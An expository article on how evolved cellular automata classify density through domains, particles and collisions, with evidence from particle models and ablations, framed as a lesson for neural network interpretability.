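# How known local rules can hide a global computation: evolved cellular automata and AI interpretability

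## Cellular automata and a task that no single cell can see

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of identical cells, each updating its state from the states of its near neighbours by one fixed rule. Scientists have used cellular automata to model fluid flow, earthquakes and road traffic, and to study how large numbers of simple parts can compute something together without central control.

In the 1990s a group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, ran an artificial form of evolution to produce cellular automata that tell whether a row of 0s and 1s contains more 1s or more 0s. One of the best rules that came out fits on a single line:

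`0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F`

Those 32 hexadecimal digits encode the 128 bits that make up the whole rule. A cell has no memory beyond its current state, and no randomness enters, so anyone can find out what a cell will do in any situation by looking up one bit. Yet Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, who evolved such rules, wrote in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (1996) that the computation is "almost always impossible to extract from the bits of the rule table". They instead worked out how the automaton arrives at its answer from recordings of it running, and explained it in terms of large patterns that appear nowhere in the table.

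Researchers who study trained neural networks often explain the parts one at a time, hoping that explaining all of them will explain the network. In a cellular automaton, the rule each cell follows is fully known from the start, so we can ask how much knowing it helps us understand the whole system.

### How a cellular automaton works

Take a ring of cells, so that the last cell is next to the first, and let each cell be in state 0 or state 1. The states of all cells at one time step make up the configuration. A cell's neighbourhood is the cell itself plus the *r* nearest cells on each side, where *r* is the radius. The rule table lists every pattern that a neighbourhood can have, together with the next state that each pattern produces in the central cell. At radius 1 a neighbourhood has three cells and therefore eight possible patterns. Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield, in *A Genetic Algorithm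 Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, give this example, in which a cell takes on the majority state of its neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All cells update at the same time. Suppose a ring of eleven cells starts as 01101000111, which has six 1s and five 0s. The first cell is 0. Its right neighbour is 1, and so is its left neighbour, which is the last cell in the row because the cells form a ring. The pattern is 101, so the table gives 1. The second cell has the pattern 011 and stays at 1. The third has 110 and stays at 1, the fourth has 101 and switches to 1, and the fifth has 010 and switches to 0. Updating the other six cells the same way gives the second line below, and another round gives the third.

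```
step 0    0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 1
step 1    1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
step 2    1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
```

A stack of configurations like this one, with time running down the page, is called a space-time diagram. Researchers usually draw 1s in black and 0s in white, so a ring of 149 cells over 149 steps becomes a picture with patches, stripes and slanting edges.

The evolved rules have radius 3, so each neighbourhood contains seven cells and each rule needs 2⁷ = 128 bits, one for each possible pattern. The hexadecimal digits list the next states in order from neighbourhood 0000000 to 1111111, with four states per digit. The second digit, 5, is 0101 in binary, so 0000100 and 0000110 produce a 0, while 0000101 and 0000111 produce a 1. These entries specify each cell's next state exactly, but none of them describes majorities on a ring of 149 cells.

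### Density classification

Density classification is the task of turning all cells to 1 if most of them start as 1, and to 0 if most start as 0. According to Mendonça's *Simply modified GKL density classifiers that reach consensus faster* (2019), Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin introduced the task in 1978. Researchers still use it as a test. For example, *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses it to measure how well cells agree when they do not all use the same communication protocol.

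An ordinary computer can do this task easily by running along the row and keeping count, but a cellular automaton has nowhere to store the count. Das and colleagues point out that the memory needed grows with the logarithm of the number of cells. A counter for 149 cells takes eight bits, and each cell has only one. No cell can organise the others either, because all cells are alike. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) lists this difficulty alongside the lack of global information. At radius 3, an influence travels at most three cells per step, so a cell on the far side of a 149-cell ring needs at least 25 steps to affect a given cell.

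In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das score a rule by the fraction of 10,000 random starting configurations on which it succeeds. Each configuration has 149 cells, an odd number, which rules out ties, and each cell is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rule runs for at most 298 steps, twice the number of cells, and succeeds only if every cell ends in the correct state and stays there. These configurations are hard cases because most have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. About two thirds have between 69 and 80 1s. A rule that always turns every cell to 1 scores about 0.5.

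The obvious candidate is the local majority rule worked through above, widened to radius 3 so that each cell takes the majority state among seven cells. Crutchfield and colleagues found that it scored zero on rings of 149, 599 and 999 cells, which is worse than a rule that ignores its input.

The ring fails to compute its overall majority even though every cell correctly computes the majority of its own neighbourhood. Small irregularities disappear within a few steps, leaving solid blocks of 0s and 1s. The last 0 before a block of 1s has four 0s in its neighbourhood, counting itself, and three 1s, so it stays a 0. The 1 across the border stays a 1 for the same reason. The border therefore never moves, whether the block of 1s is five cells long or a hundred. This happened in the eleven-cell ring, which began with a majority of 1s but ended with a block of four 0s that no further step will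 remove.

### Why no rule is perfect

Other rules can do better, but Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no single two-state rule of finite radius classifies every configuration correctly on rings of all sizes. Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem* that a much simpler proof appeared in 2024.

To see why, suppose that a perfect rule exists. It can never change the majority from one step to the next. If it did, it would go on to settle on the new majority, because the configuration after one step is also a possible starting configuration, and that would be the wrong answer for the original one. Now place a single 1 in a long stretch of 0s and count the 1s one step later.

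- If it leaves exactly one, then a ring with a single 1 in it always has a single 1 in it, and never becomes all 0s.
- If it leaves none, build a ring with one solid block of 1s and many lone 1s scattered far apart among the 0s, so that the 1s are ahead by one cell. All the lone 1s vanish in a single step. The block can grow only at its two edges, by at most *r* cells each, so with enough lone 1s the majority flips.
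- If it leaves two or more, build the same kind of ring with the 0s ahead by one cell. The lone 1s multiply, the block can lose only a few cells at its edges, and the majority flips the other way.

No such rule exists under the theorem's conditions, but people have found perfect solutions by relaxing them. *Solving two-dimensional density classification problem with two probabilistic cellular automata* (Fukś, 2015) describes one for a ring that uses two radius-1 rules in succession. The first is a model of road traffic, in which a 1 moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays where it is. This keeps the number of 1s constant and spreads them out. If 0s are in the majority, no two 1s are adjacent after about half as many steps as there are cells. The radius-1 majority rule, which can't solve the task on its own, then completes it by removing the isolated 1s. However,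 as Crutchfield and colleagues remark, something outside the cells has to count the steps and switch the rule everywhere at once.

Other solutions change the cell states, the update order or the connections between cells. Perrotin, Balbi and Ruivo (2024), in *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet*, add sixteen extra cell states and update the cells one after another from left to right. The updates act like a read-write head that goes round the ring, crossing off one 0 and one 1 per lap until only one kind remains. Balbi and colleagues keep the majority rule but change the connections. In one of their networks, a single node takes input from all the others, and each remaining node copies the one before it. This network solves the problem but gives up locality altogether. They do not yet know whether the majority rule can succeed in a family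 of networks in which every node has a bounded number of inputs.

### Evolving rules instead of writing them

The Santa Fe group wanted to find out what kinds of collective computation an automatic search would produce, and whether they could understand the results. They did not need a good density classifier, since any computer can count bits. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which imitates biological evolution by selecting, recombining and mutating candidate solutions.

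They used radius 3 because rules with smaller radii performed poorly. None of the 256 radius-1 rules scores noticeably above 0.5, and the best rule from 300 runs of the search at radius 2 scored only 0.58 on 149 cells. At radius 3 there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to search exhaustively.

Each run began with 100 random rule tables. The program tested each table on 100 starting configurations, ranked the tables by the fraction they classified correctly, and copied the best 20 unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 80 by crossover, which meant picking two of the best 20, cutting both at the same random place, and joining the front of one to the back of the other. It then flipped each bit of the offspring with probability 0.016, which changed about two bits per table on average. A run lasted 100 generations, each with new test configurations, and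 tried only about 8,000 tables. The group did 300 runs, each starting from a different random set of tables.

During the search, the program drew its test configurations evenly from all densities, from nearly all 0s to nearly all 1s. Most of these are much easier to classify than the near-ties used in the final scoring. Mitchell and colleagues explain that near-ties were too hard at the beginning, when the search could rarely find any improvement on its random rules. Later in a run, the easy configurations became a handicap because a mediocre rule already classified most of them correctly. The program selected rules only by the fraction of configurations they classified correctly, and nothing in it specified how a rule should do the task.

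Crutchfield and colleagues found that every run ended with one of three kinds of rule. In 11 runs the best rules were default rules, which turn almost any configuration into all 0s, or almost any configuration into all 1s, and so are right half the time. In 280 runs they were block-expanding rules. A rule of this kind goes to all 0s, say, unless the starting configuration happens to contain a block of about seven adjacent 1s, in which case the block grows until it fills the ring. In the remaining 9 runs the search produced particle rules, in which moving boundaries between patterned regions carry information across the ring. The line of digits at the beginning is one of these. The group published two examples of each kind, with these scores:

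| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority, written by hand | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Default, to all 0s | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Default, to all 1s | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| Block-expanding, grows blocks of 0s | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Block-expanding, grows blocks of 1s | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Particle, example a | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Particle, example b | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

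Block expansion works to the extent that a long block of 1s is a sign of many 1s overall. An entirely local process can detect this statistical cue, which is somewhat useful on 149 cells but less so on larger rings. A little under half of random rings of 149 cells contain a run of at least seven 1s. On 999 cells, about 98 per cent do, whichever state is in the majority. On rings that large, the rule that grows blocks of 1s turns almost everything to 1, so in practice it is a default rule. The scores in the right-hand column are consistent with this.

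The particle rules stay more accurate as the ring grows. Example a loses less than five percentage points between 149 and 999 cells, even though larger rings are harder because the share of 1s in a random configuration tends to be closer to half. Example b loses more than twelve points but stays well above chance. The difference between block-expanding and particle rules shows clearly only on harder configurations and larger rings. Das and colleagues report that both kinds scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on the easy configurations used in the search.

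There are better rules than these. Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin wrote one by hand in 1978 that scores 81.5 per cent on 149 cells, by Mendonça's figures. Searches that evolved the test configurations along with the rules, making the tests harder as the rules improved, reached 86.0 per cent, according to *Gene Expression Programming*. Wolz and de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, then reported a few thousand rules that beat the previous best, which puts the record above 86 per cent. Crutchfield and colleagues had guessed that the best possible score for radius 3 was near 85 per cent. Nobody has proved what the maximum is, and Mendonça notes that the impossibility theorem sets no upper bound below 100 per cent.

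### The same task in a neural network

Crutchfield and colleagues point out that a two-layer neural network can easily do density classification. Each of 149 input units, called neurons, takes the state of one cell, and all of them connect to a single output neuron. A neuron's activation is the value it takes on for a given input, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the activation passing along it. If every weight is 1 and the output neuron fires when its total reaches 75, the network is always right, and anyone who reads the weights can see why. Large trained networks have billions of weights that nobody chose by hand, and the people who study them look for larger units of explanation. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that represents something in the input or the task. A circuit is a set of features or network parts, with their connections,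 that together carry out some behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations.

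## How an evolved automaton computes with domains and particles

On a random ring of 149 cells, the 32-digit rule usually clears the initial disorder within ten or twenty steps, leaving solid white regions (0s), solid black regions (1s) and checkerboard regions of alternating 0s and 1s. The edges between these regions run in straight lines down the space-time diagram, and each kind of edge has its own speed. When two edges meet, they either disappear or produce a different edge, and eventually one colour fills the ring.

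Crutchfield and colleagues explain the rule entirely in terms of these regions and edges, using a method Crutchfield had developed with James Hanson as part of a framework called computational mechanics. They call the regions domains and the edges particles, and both terms have exact definitions.

### What counts as a domain

A domain is a region of space and time filled by one regular pattern that the rule maps onto itself. The pattern can leave some cells free to vary, so formally a domain is a set of strings of 0s and 1s. Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, set two conditions for such a set, Λ:

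- The rule maps the set onto itself. If Φ is one update of every cell, then Φᵖ(Λ) = Λ for some finite number of steps *p*.
- The pattern looks the same at every site. More exactly, Λ is a regular language, which means that a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can read a string from left to right and tell whether it belongs to Λ. The smallest machine that does this must be able to get from each of its states to every other.

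Under the evolved rule, the all-0 and all-1 patterns meet both conditions. The checkerboard does too, since 0101 becomes 1010 and then 0101 again. A row of 0s followed by 1s does not meet both, even under the local majority rule, which leaves the row unchanged. A machine reading that row can pass from the 0s to the 1s but cannot return, so the row counts as two domains with a boundary between them.

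### Rule 18, where the domain is hard to see

Elementary rule 18, one of the 256 rules of radius 1, has space-time diagrams that look random, so it is a better test of the definition than an easily recognized checkerboard. The rule produces a 1 only from the neighbourhoods 001 and 100. After some time, every second cell is 0 over most of a typical configuration, while the cells in between can be either 0 or 1. The machine for this domain alternates between two states, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts either 0 or 1.

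Here is a short stretch of rule 18 over two steps. The rows get shorter because the cells at the ends depend on neighbours outside the picture.

```
step 0   1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1
step 1     1 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0
step 2       0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

If the cells of the top row are numbered from 0, all the 1s up to cell 6 are on even-numbered cells, and all the 1s from cell 9 onwards are on odd-numbered cells. Each part fits the domain, but the two are offset by one cell. Reading from the left, the pattern first breaks at cell 9, which holds a 1 where the domain requires a 0; reading from the right, it first breaks at cell 6. The stretch from cell 6 to cell 9, 1001, is a particle. One step later the particle has shrunk to 11, and after another step it is a pair of 1s with six 0s between them. In general, a particle of rule 18 is any pair of 1s with an even number of 0s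 between them, including none.

Rule 18 has only this kind of particle, and when two of them collide they destroy each other. Pivato, in *Defect Particle Kinematics in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, credits Peter Grassberger with first observing such defects, in rule 18 and four other elementary rules. Sabrié and Törmä (2023), in *Limit dynamics of elementary cellular automaton 18*, call them kinks. The rule never creates new kinks, and in generic infinite configurations they vanish only in pairs. Where there are no kinks, rule 18 gives the same results as rule 90, which makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. A lone kink's movement depends on the surrounding pattern, but the kink has no effect on that pattern. Erasing the kink and then running the rule gives the same result as running the rule and then erasing the kink.

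The particles' long-run statistics are less settled. Crutchfield and colleagues cite proofs that the particles move like random walkers. If many of them behaved like independent random walkers that annihilate on contact, their density would fall as 1/√*t*. *Randomized Cellular Automata* reports that Grassberger found this rate, but it is still a conjecture. Sabrié and Törmä also found a mistake in a published proof of the weaker claim that the density falls to zero.

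### Filtering out the domains

Once someone has identified a rule's domains, a simple program can filter them out. *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1998) describes how to build it by taking the small machine that reads each domain and connecting these machines with transitions from one domain to another. The combined machine scans a configuration from left to right, printing white for each cell that continues the current domain and black for each cell where it has to cross a boundary. It may need to read several cells at the start to identify the domain, so on a ring it sometimes has to go round again. Repeating the scan for every time step leaves only the boundaries. For rule 18, this turns apparent noise into wandering tracks that meet and vanish in pairs.

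A boundary counts as a particle if it stays narrow and its pattern repeats after a fixed number of steps, called its period. Its velocity is the distance it moves in one period divided by the length of the period. For example, a boundary that shifts six cells to the right every two steps has velocity 3. Rule 18's particles have no fixed period, and Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield use a looser definition for them, in which the set of possible boundary patterns, rather than a single pattern, has to repeat. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018) links this difference to the surrounding domains, reporting that particles move deterministically when the domains have explicit symmetries, as a checkerboard does, while domains with random elements produce random particles.

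### The catalogue of the evolved rule

The evolved rule's domains are visible without a filter, so the group needed no automatic procedure to find them. Three domains allow six boundaries, one for each ordered pair, and all six occur. Crutchfield and colleagues label the boundaries with Greek letters. Velocities are in cells per step, and positive values mean movement to the right.

| Particle | Left of it | Right of it | Velocity |
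|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | white | black | none, splits at once |
| beta | black | white | 0 |
| gamma | white | checkerboard | −1 |
| mu | checkerboard | black | +1 |
| delta | checkerboard | white | −3 |
| eta | black | checkerboard | +3 |

Alpha is the boundary that makes the rule work. Under the local majority rule, a border between white and black stays where it is whichever colour is on the left. The evolved rule leaves the border alone only when black is on the left. When white is on the left, the border splits into a gamma and a mu, with a checkerboard growing between them:

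```
step 0   0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1
step 1   0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 2   0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1
```

The checkerboard expands by one cell per step into the white region and one into the black region. Das and colleagues point out that the checkerboard depends on two entries in the rule table, which must map 1010101 to 1 and 0101010 to 0. The edges delta and eta erase the checkerboard. They move three cells per step, the fastest any influence can travel at radius 3.

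These are the possible events when no more than two particles are involved:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| alpha splits | gamma and mu |
| beta meets gamma | eta |
| mu meets beta | delta |
| eta meets delta | beta |
| eta meets mu | both vanish, leaving black |
| gamma meets delta | both vanish, leaving white |

Only five pairs of stable particles can collide, because two neighbouring particles must have the same domain between them and the one on the left must be moving right relative to the other. The result of each collision fits the domains on either side of the pair. When beta meets gamma, for instance, black is on the left and checkerboard is on the right, and the collision produces eta, the boundary between those two. When eta meets mu, black is on both sides, so no boundary is needed. Three particles can also collide at once, but the group left those collisions out of the catalogue.

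Other rules have nearly the same domains, particles and collisions. Das and colleagues found that the rule Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin wrote by hand in 1978 has the same three domains, with identical particles, velocities and collisions. In *Evolving Memory*, Rocha analysed an evolved rule that differs from the 32-digit rule in two of its 128 bits. He found the same domains and velocities and observed the same three collisions that produce a new particle.

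### How two blocks compete

Suppose a white block of 10 cells lies to the left of a black block of 14 cells. The ring is black to the left of the white block and white to the right of the black block, so there is a beta at each outer end. The border between the two blocks is an alpha. If the alpha is at position 0, the betas are at −10 and 14.

| Step | Event | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alpha splits into gamma, moving left, and mu, moving right | 0 |
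| 10 | Gamma reaches the left beta, and an eta sets off to the right | −10 |
| 14 | Mu reaches the right beta, and a delta sets off to the left | 14 |
| 16 | Eta and delta meet and leave a beta | 8 |

By step 14 the checkerboard covers both blocks except for the part that eta has already turned black. Eta and delta then clear the remaining checkerboard from opposite ends, eta leaving black behind it and delta leaving white. At step *t* eta is at −10 + 3(*t* − 10) and delta is at 14 − 3(*t* − 14), so they meet at *t* = 16. Eta has covered more ground by then because it started four steps earlier.

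The new border is at position 8, eight cells to the right of the old one. Between −10 and 14 there are now 18 black cells and 6 white cells, so black has gained 4. In general, for a white block of length *W* and a black block of length *B*, the new border is 2(*B* − *W*) cells to the right of the old one, and black gains *B* − *W* cells. If the white block is longer, both numbers are negative, so the border moves left and white gains cells. If the blocks are equal, the border ends up where it began. The process also triples the difference between the number of black and white cells, in this case from 4 to 12.

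The white that survives is 2*W* − *B* cells long, and this length is zero when the black block is twice as long as the white one. If the black block is longer than that, eta catches mu at step 2*W*, before mu reaches the right beta. For example, with a white block of 10 cells and a black block of 25, gamma still reaches its beta at step 10, and eta then follows mu at three times mu's speed. It catches mu at step 20, at position 20, five cells short of the right beta. Both vanish, and everything from the black region on the left as far as position 25 is then black. If the white block is more than twice as long as the black one, delta catches gamma in the same way, and the black block disappears.

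These calculations treat particles as points and collisions as instantaneous. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell make the same simplifications in the simulations they use to test the account, but they note that real particles have width and real collisions take time. Beta, for example, settles into the form 1110 1000, with an extra 0 and 1 at the border. Events in the automaton therefore happen a few steps earlier or later than in the table, and a very close competition can have the wrong outcome.

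After a competition, the new beta is the outer edge of larger blocks, which then compete in turn. On a ring, the process can end with one white block and one black block that share the same beta at their far ends. Suppose there are 70 white cells and 79 black ones. Gamma reaches the beta at step 70, nine steps before mu would have. That collision removes the beta, so mu keeps going until eta catches it at step 140, leaving the whole ring black. At this last stage the longer block wins however small its lead, apart from the effects of particle width. In Crutchfield and colleagues' test on 10,000 random starting configurations, the rule took 81 steps on average to settle, and at most 227.

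### What the particles carry and where the decisions happen

A beta or an alpha marks a place where the local evidence is evenly split. A stretch of *k* black cells on one side of the border and *k* white cells on the other is exactly half 1s, whatever *k* is, so a cell near the border has no information about which block is longer. The checkerboard is also exactly half 1s. Das and colleagues say that it and the beta can persist because the rule neither raises nor lowers the density of an evenly balanced pattern. *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1997) describes both as signals that the classification has to happen later, at a larger scale.

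Gamma borders the white block and mu borders the black block. Because they travel at equal speeds in opposite directions, the point midway between them is always where the alpha was. At these speeds, gamma takes *W* steps to cross the white block and mu takes *B* steps to cross the black one. The shorter block therefore produces the earlier collision, which lets the automaton compare the two lengths without counting cells.

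Until gamma or mu reaches a beta, the outcome is encoded only in the distances the two particles still have to travel. A collision between gamma and beta means that the white block has run out, and the resulting eta spreads black. A collision between mu and beta means that the black block has run out, and the resulting delta spreads white. If both collisions happen, eta and delta meet, and the position of the new beta encodes how much longer one block was than the other. Crutchfield and colleagues locate the decisions in the collisions because each one combines two pieces of information from different places into a single particle whose type or position depends on both.

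They give the domains a smaller role. Continuing a checkerboard takes a small, fixed amount of memory however wide it gets, so the domains are necessary but contribute little to the computation that the global task requires. Rocha gives them a larger role, describing domains as memory in which the automaton keeps intermediate results and particles as the means of communicating those results. His best evidence comes from rules he evolved for the harder task of turning the ring black only if each half of it had a black majority. One of these rules has a fourth domain, with the repeating pattern 110, that does not spread into white or black regions. It holds the result for one part of the ring in place until a particle arrives from elsewhere.

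Rocha also objects to calling the process a computation. He prefers to call it a dynamic integration of information, partly because a computer's memory keeps its value no matter when anything reads it, while a domain lasts only until a particle sweeps across it. This disagreement is more about the word than the mechanism, since Rocha's catalogue and the Santa Fe group's describe the same particle movements and collision results. The two readings are also compatible on the evolved density rule, where a white block stores its length, but the length doesn't affect the answer until a gamma has crossed the block.

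### Two ways to get the answer wrong

The 32-digit rule almost always settles on all 0s or all 1s in time, so nearly all its errors come from settling on the wrong one. Crutchfield and colleagues trace these errors to two causes.

Some errors happen before the condensation time, the first step at which the whole configuration consists of domains and the boundaries between them. The particle account applies only from that step. For the rule that Rocha analysed, Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1996), in *Embedded-Particle Computation in Evolved Cellular Automata*, measured an average condensation time of 16 steps on 149 cells. Until then, the rule turns local mixtures into solid blocks, which can change the majority. In one example from Crutchfield and colleagues, 48 per cent of the cells started as 1s, but by step 8 the ring had condensed into black regions totalling 65 cells and white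 regions totalling 44. The particles then compared the blocks correctly, and the ring turned black, which was the wrong answer for the starting configuration.

Other errors come from how the blocks are arranged. In a second example, 52 per cent of the cells started as 1s, and at step 8 black was still ahead, by 65 cells to 61. But some of the black was in islands surrounded by white, and the particles cut these islands off one at a time. The remaining white region was then large enough to win.

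A made-up case shows how easily this can happen. A ring of 149 cells has one black block of 52 cells and five black islands of 5 cells each, separated from one another and from the large block by white gaps of 12. Black has the majority, with 77 cells to white's 72. Each island is less than half as long as the white gap to its left, so by the rules above it disappears within 10 steps. That leaves 52 black cells against 97 white ones, and by step 104 the ring is entirely white. Every collision follows the catalogue, but each competition compares only neighbouring blocks, so a black surplus elsewhere on the ring cannot affect an island before it disappears. Crutchfield and colleagues report that errors of this kind become more common as the ring gets larger, and that they account for the rule's lower scores on 599 and 999 cells.

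The rule is also better at recognising white majorities than black ones. On a set of 10,000 configurations, half with each majority, it correctly classified 81 per cent of the white-majority ones and 74 per cent of the black-majority ones. The catalogue is symmetric between the colours, since swapping black with white and left with right turns gamma into mu and delta into eta, and leaves beta unchanged. The imbalance must therefore come from something the catalogue leaves out, such as the steps before condensation or the exact shapes of the particles. The hand-written rule of 1978 has the same catalogue but a higher score, and Das and colleagues attribute the difference partly to asymmetries in the evolved rule.

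In example b, the other particle rule in the table of scores, the velocities themselves are unequal. That rule uses stripes with the repeating pattern 011 where the 32-digit rule uses a checkerboard, and its colours swap roles, so the border with black on the left is the one that splits. One edge of the stripes stays still and the other moves right at one and a half cells per step, while the boundary that corresponds to beta moves right at one cell per step. A boundary therefore crosses the black block at an effective speed of one cell per step, but the white block at only half a cell per step. White's net gain from a competition is 2*W* − *B* rather than *W* − *B*, so a white block grows whenever it is more than half as long as the black block next to it. Crutchfield and colleagues ran both rules on a configuration in which 52 per cent of the cells were 1s. Under example b, the configuration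 condensed into 85 black cells and 64 white ones, then turned completely white. The 32-digit rule, whose speeds are equal, classified the same configuration correctly.

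## Evidence that the particles explain the performance

The Santa Fe group found the particles by looking at pictures of automata running, and people can see patterns that play no part in producing the result. An explanation based on collisions can also fit any single run after the fact, because some sequence of collisions always comes before the final colour. The group tested two predictions that follow if the particles produce the result. A simulation containing only particles should be right about as often as the automaton, and preventing a domain from forming should make the rules that use it less accurate without affecting other rules.

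### A simulation without cells

Hordijk and colleagues built a particle model of a rule from its catalogue of domains, particles, speeds and collision results, together with a statistical description of the ring at the condensation time. To get this description, they ran the rule from 10,000 random starting configurations, stopped each run at condensation, and scanned the ring with a version of the domain filter that also detects particles. They counted how often the filter made each possible change of internal state and turned the counts into probabilities.

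They then used the filter to generate rings instead of reading them. It changes state at random, with the measured probabilities, and writes a piece of domain or a particle at each of 149 sites. This produces a list of particles with their types and positions, which a program then follows without looking anything up in the rule table. It uses the particles' positions and speeds to work out which two will meet first, jumps to that moment, replaces them with whatever the catalogue gives, and repeats until no particles remain or the time limit runs out. If no particles remain, a single domain fills the ring, and the program checks whether it is the correct one.

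An invented list of particles doesn't come from an actual starting configuration, so the right answer has to be set another way. In a 1996 version of the model, Hordijk and colleagues collected separate statistics for starting configurations with a majority of 0s and those with a majority of 1s. They drew each list from one set of statistics or the other, and the majority for that set was the right answer.

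The model simplifies the automaton in five ways. It skips everything before condensation and keeps only the measured outcome. Its particles have no width and its collisions take no time, as in the earlier block competitions. No more than two particles can collide at once. In a real automaton, the result of a collision can also depend on how the two repeating patterns line up when they meet, but the model picks a result at random, in the proportions observed. This last simplification doesn't affect the density rules, where each kind of collision has only one result.

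The 1996 version also simplified the particles' layout by placing them at random positions on the ring. For the best density rule tested, which is the one Rocha analysed, the model scored 0.590 while the automaton scored 0.770. Hordijk and colleagues attributed the gap to the lost distances between particles, which are the widths of the domains. With random positions, white and black regions are about equally wide on average, whichever colour should win. If the rule works by comparing the widths of neighbouring blocks, scrambling the widths should lower the score to near chance, as it did. The 1998 version fills in the ring site by site, which restores the typical width of each kind of domain, and it predicted 0.769 for the same rule.

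### Six rules from one run

A single close match could be luck, so it helps to test models of several rules that work differently. The run that produced the 32-digit rule also produced other rules suited to this test. The 32-digit rule appeared in generation 64, and Crutchfield and colleagues traced its ancestors back to the default rules of the first seven generations.

In generation 8, crossover joined the front of a table containing mostly 0s to the back of a table containing mostly 1s. The offspring turned the ring to all 1s unless the starting configuration had very few 1s, in which case it usually turned the ring to all 0s. Many of the configurations used in the search had few 1s, so the fraction classified correctly there rose from 0.50 to 0.61. On the near-ties used for the final scores, the fraction was still 0.500.

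Under the generation 13 rule, the border between white (0s) on the left and black (1s) on the right took three forms. One, alpha, split and started a competition between the two blocks. The other two let the white block grow until it filled the ring. At least one of these block-growing borders appeared in 86 per cent of random starts with a black majority. Under the generation 17 rule, this happened in 12 per cent, so the competition between blocks usually decided the outcome.

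The later improvements were smaller. Beta drifted to the right under the generation 17 rule and stood still from generation 18 on. By generation 33 the block-growing borders were gone. The generation 33 rule still tended to turn too much of the ring black before condensation, and 62 per cent of its errors were on starts with a white majority, compared with 43 per cent for the 32-digit rule.

Crutchfield and colleagues, working with Hordijk, compared the six rules with their particle models on 149 cells:

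| Generation | What the rule does | Automaton | Particle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All 1s, unless the start has very few 1s | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 13 | Grows blocks of 0s | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| 17 | Mostly competition between blocks; beta drifts | 0.595 | 0.601 |
| 18 | Beta stands still | 0.691 | 0.747 |
| 33 | No block-growing borders | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| 64 | The 32-digit rule | 0.775 | 0.775 |

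The model scores rise in the same order as the real ones, and four of the six are within about one percentage point. The match for generation 8 is weak evidence, since any model that nearly always ends in black will score 0.5.

The generation 18 model is the least accurate, and its predicted performance of 0.747 is too high. This rule sometimes produces a long-lived pattern that isn't in the catalogue, and the filter doesn't count the ring as condensed until that pattern has died out. By then much of the competition is over, so the model covers only the last stages, which it predicts correctly. The earlier model, with randomly scattered particles, predicted 0.668 for this rule, which is closer to the actual performance. That was probably partly luck, with one error offsetting another. For generation 33, Crutchfield and colleagues suspect errors in the estimated particle frequencies.

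The agreement is good evidence about what happens after condensation, but the model's statistics already include the effects of earlier errors. When the statistics are kept separately for each majority, if a start with a black majority condenses into a mostly white ring, that ring is counted in the black-majority statistics. The model then draws similar rings and produces wrong answers at about the actual rate. This reproduces the effect of the early error without explaining it, even though errors before condensation are one of the two main reasons the 32-digit rule fails.

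The scores are also totals, so a model could fail as often as the automaton but on different kinds of configuration. The two can't be compared run by run because the model generates its own particle lists. Crutchfield and colleagues did also compare the average time to settle. A stricter test would be to start the particle model from the actual particles on a condensed ring and check whether it ends in the same colour as the automaton.

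The scores can't be predicted from the catalogue without the measured frequencies. The hand-written rule of 1978 has the same catalogue as the best evolved rule that Das and colleagues tested, but it scored 0.816 against 0.769 on 149 cells and stayed about 0.04 ahead on 599 and 999 cells. Das and colleagues measured the frequencies by running the automaton, and the catalogue also came from recorded runs. Pita (2026), in *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata*, points out that the established methods all infer structure from observed behaviour.

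### Removing the checkerboard

The models show that particles are enough to reproduce most of the performance. Testing whether they are also necessary requires removing them, which Crutchfield and colleagues did by changing the two table entries that the checkerboard depends on.

Flipping one or both entries made no difference to the generation 8 rule, which still classified 0.61 of the search configurations correctly and scored 0.500 on the harder test. The generation 13 rule also produces checkerboards, and removing them had no significant effect either. The generation 17 rule's score fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on the search configurations and from 0.595 to 0.54 on the harder test. The drop on the harder test was about eleven times the standard deviation of the measurement and removed more than half of the rule's advantage over guessing.

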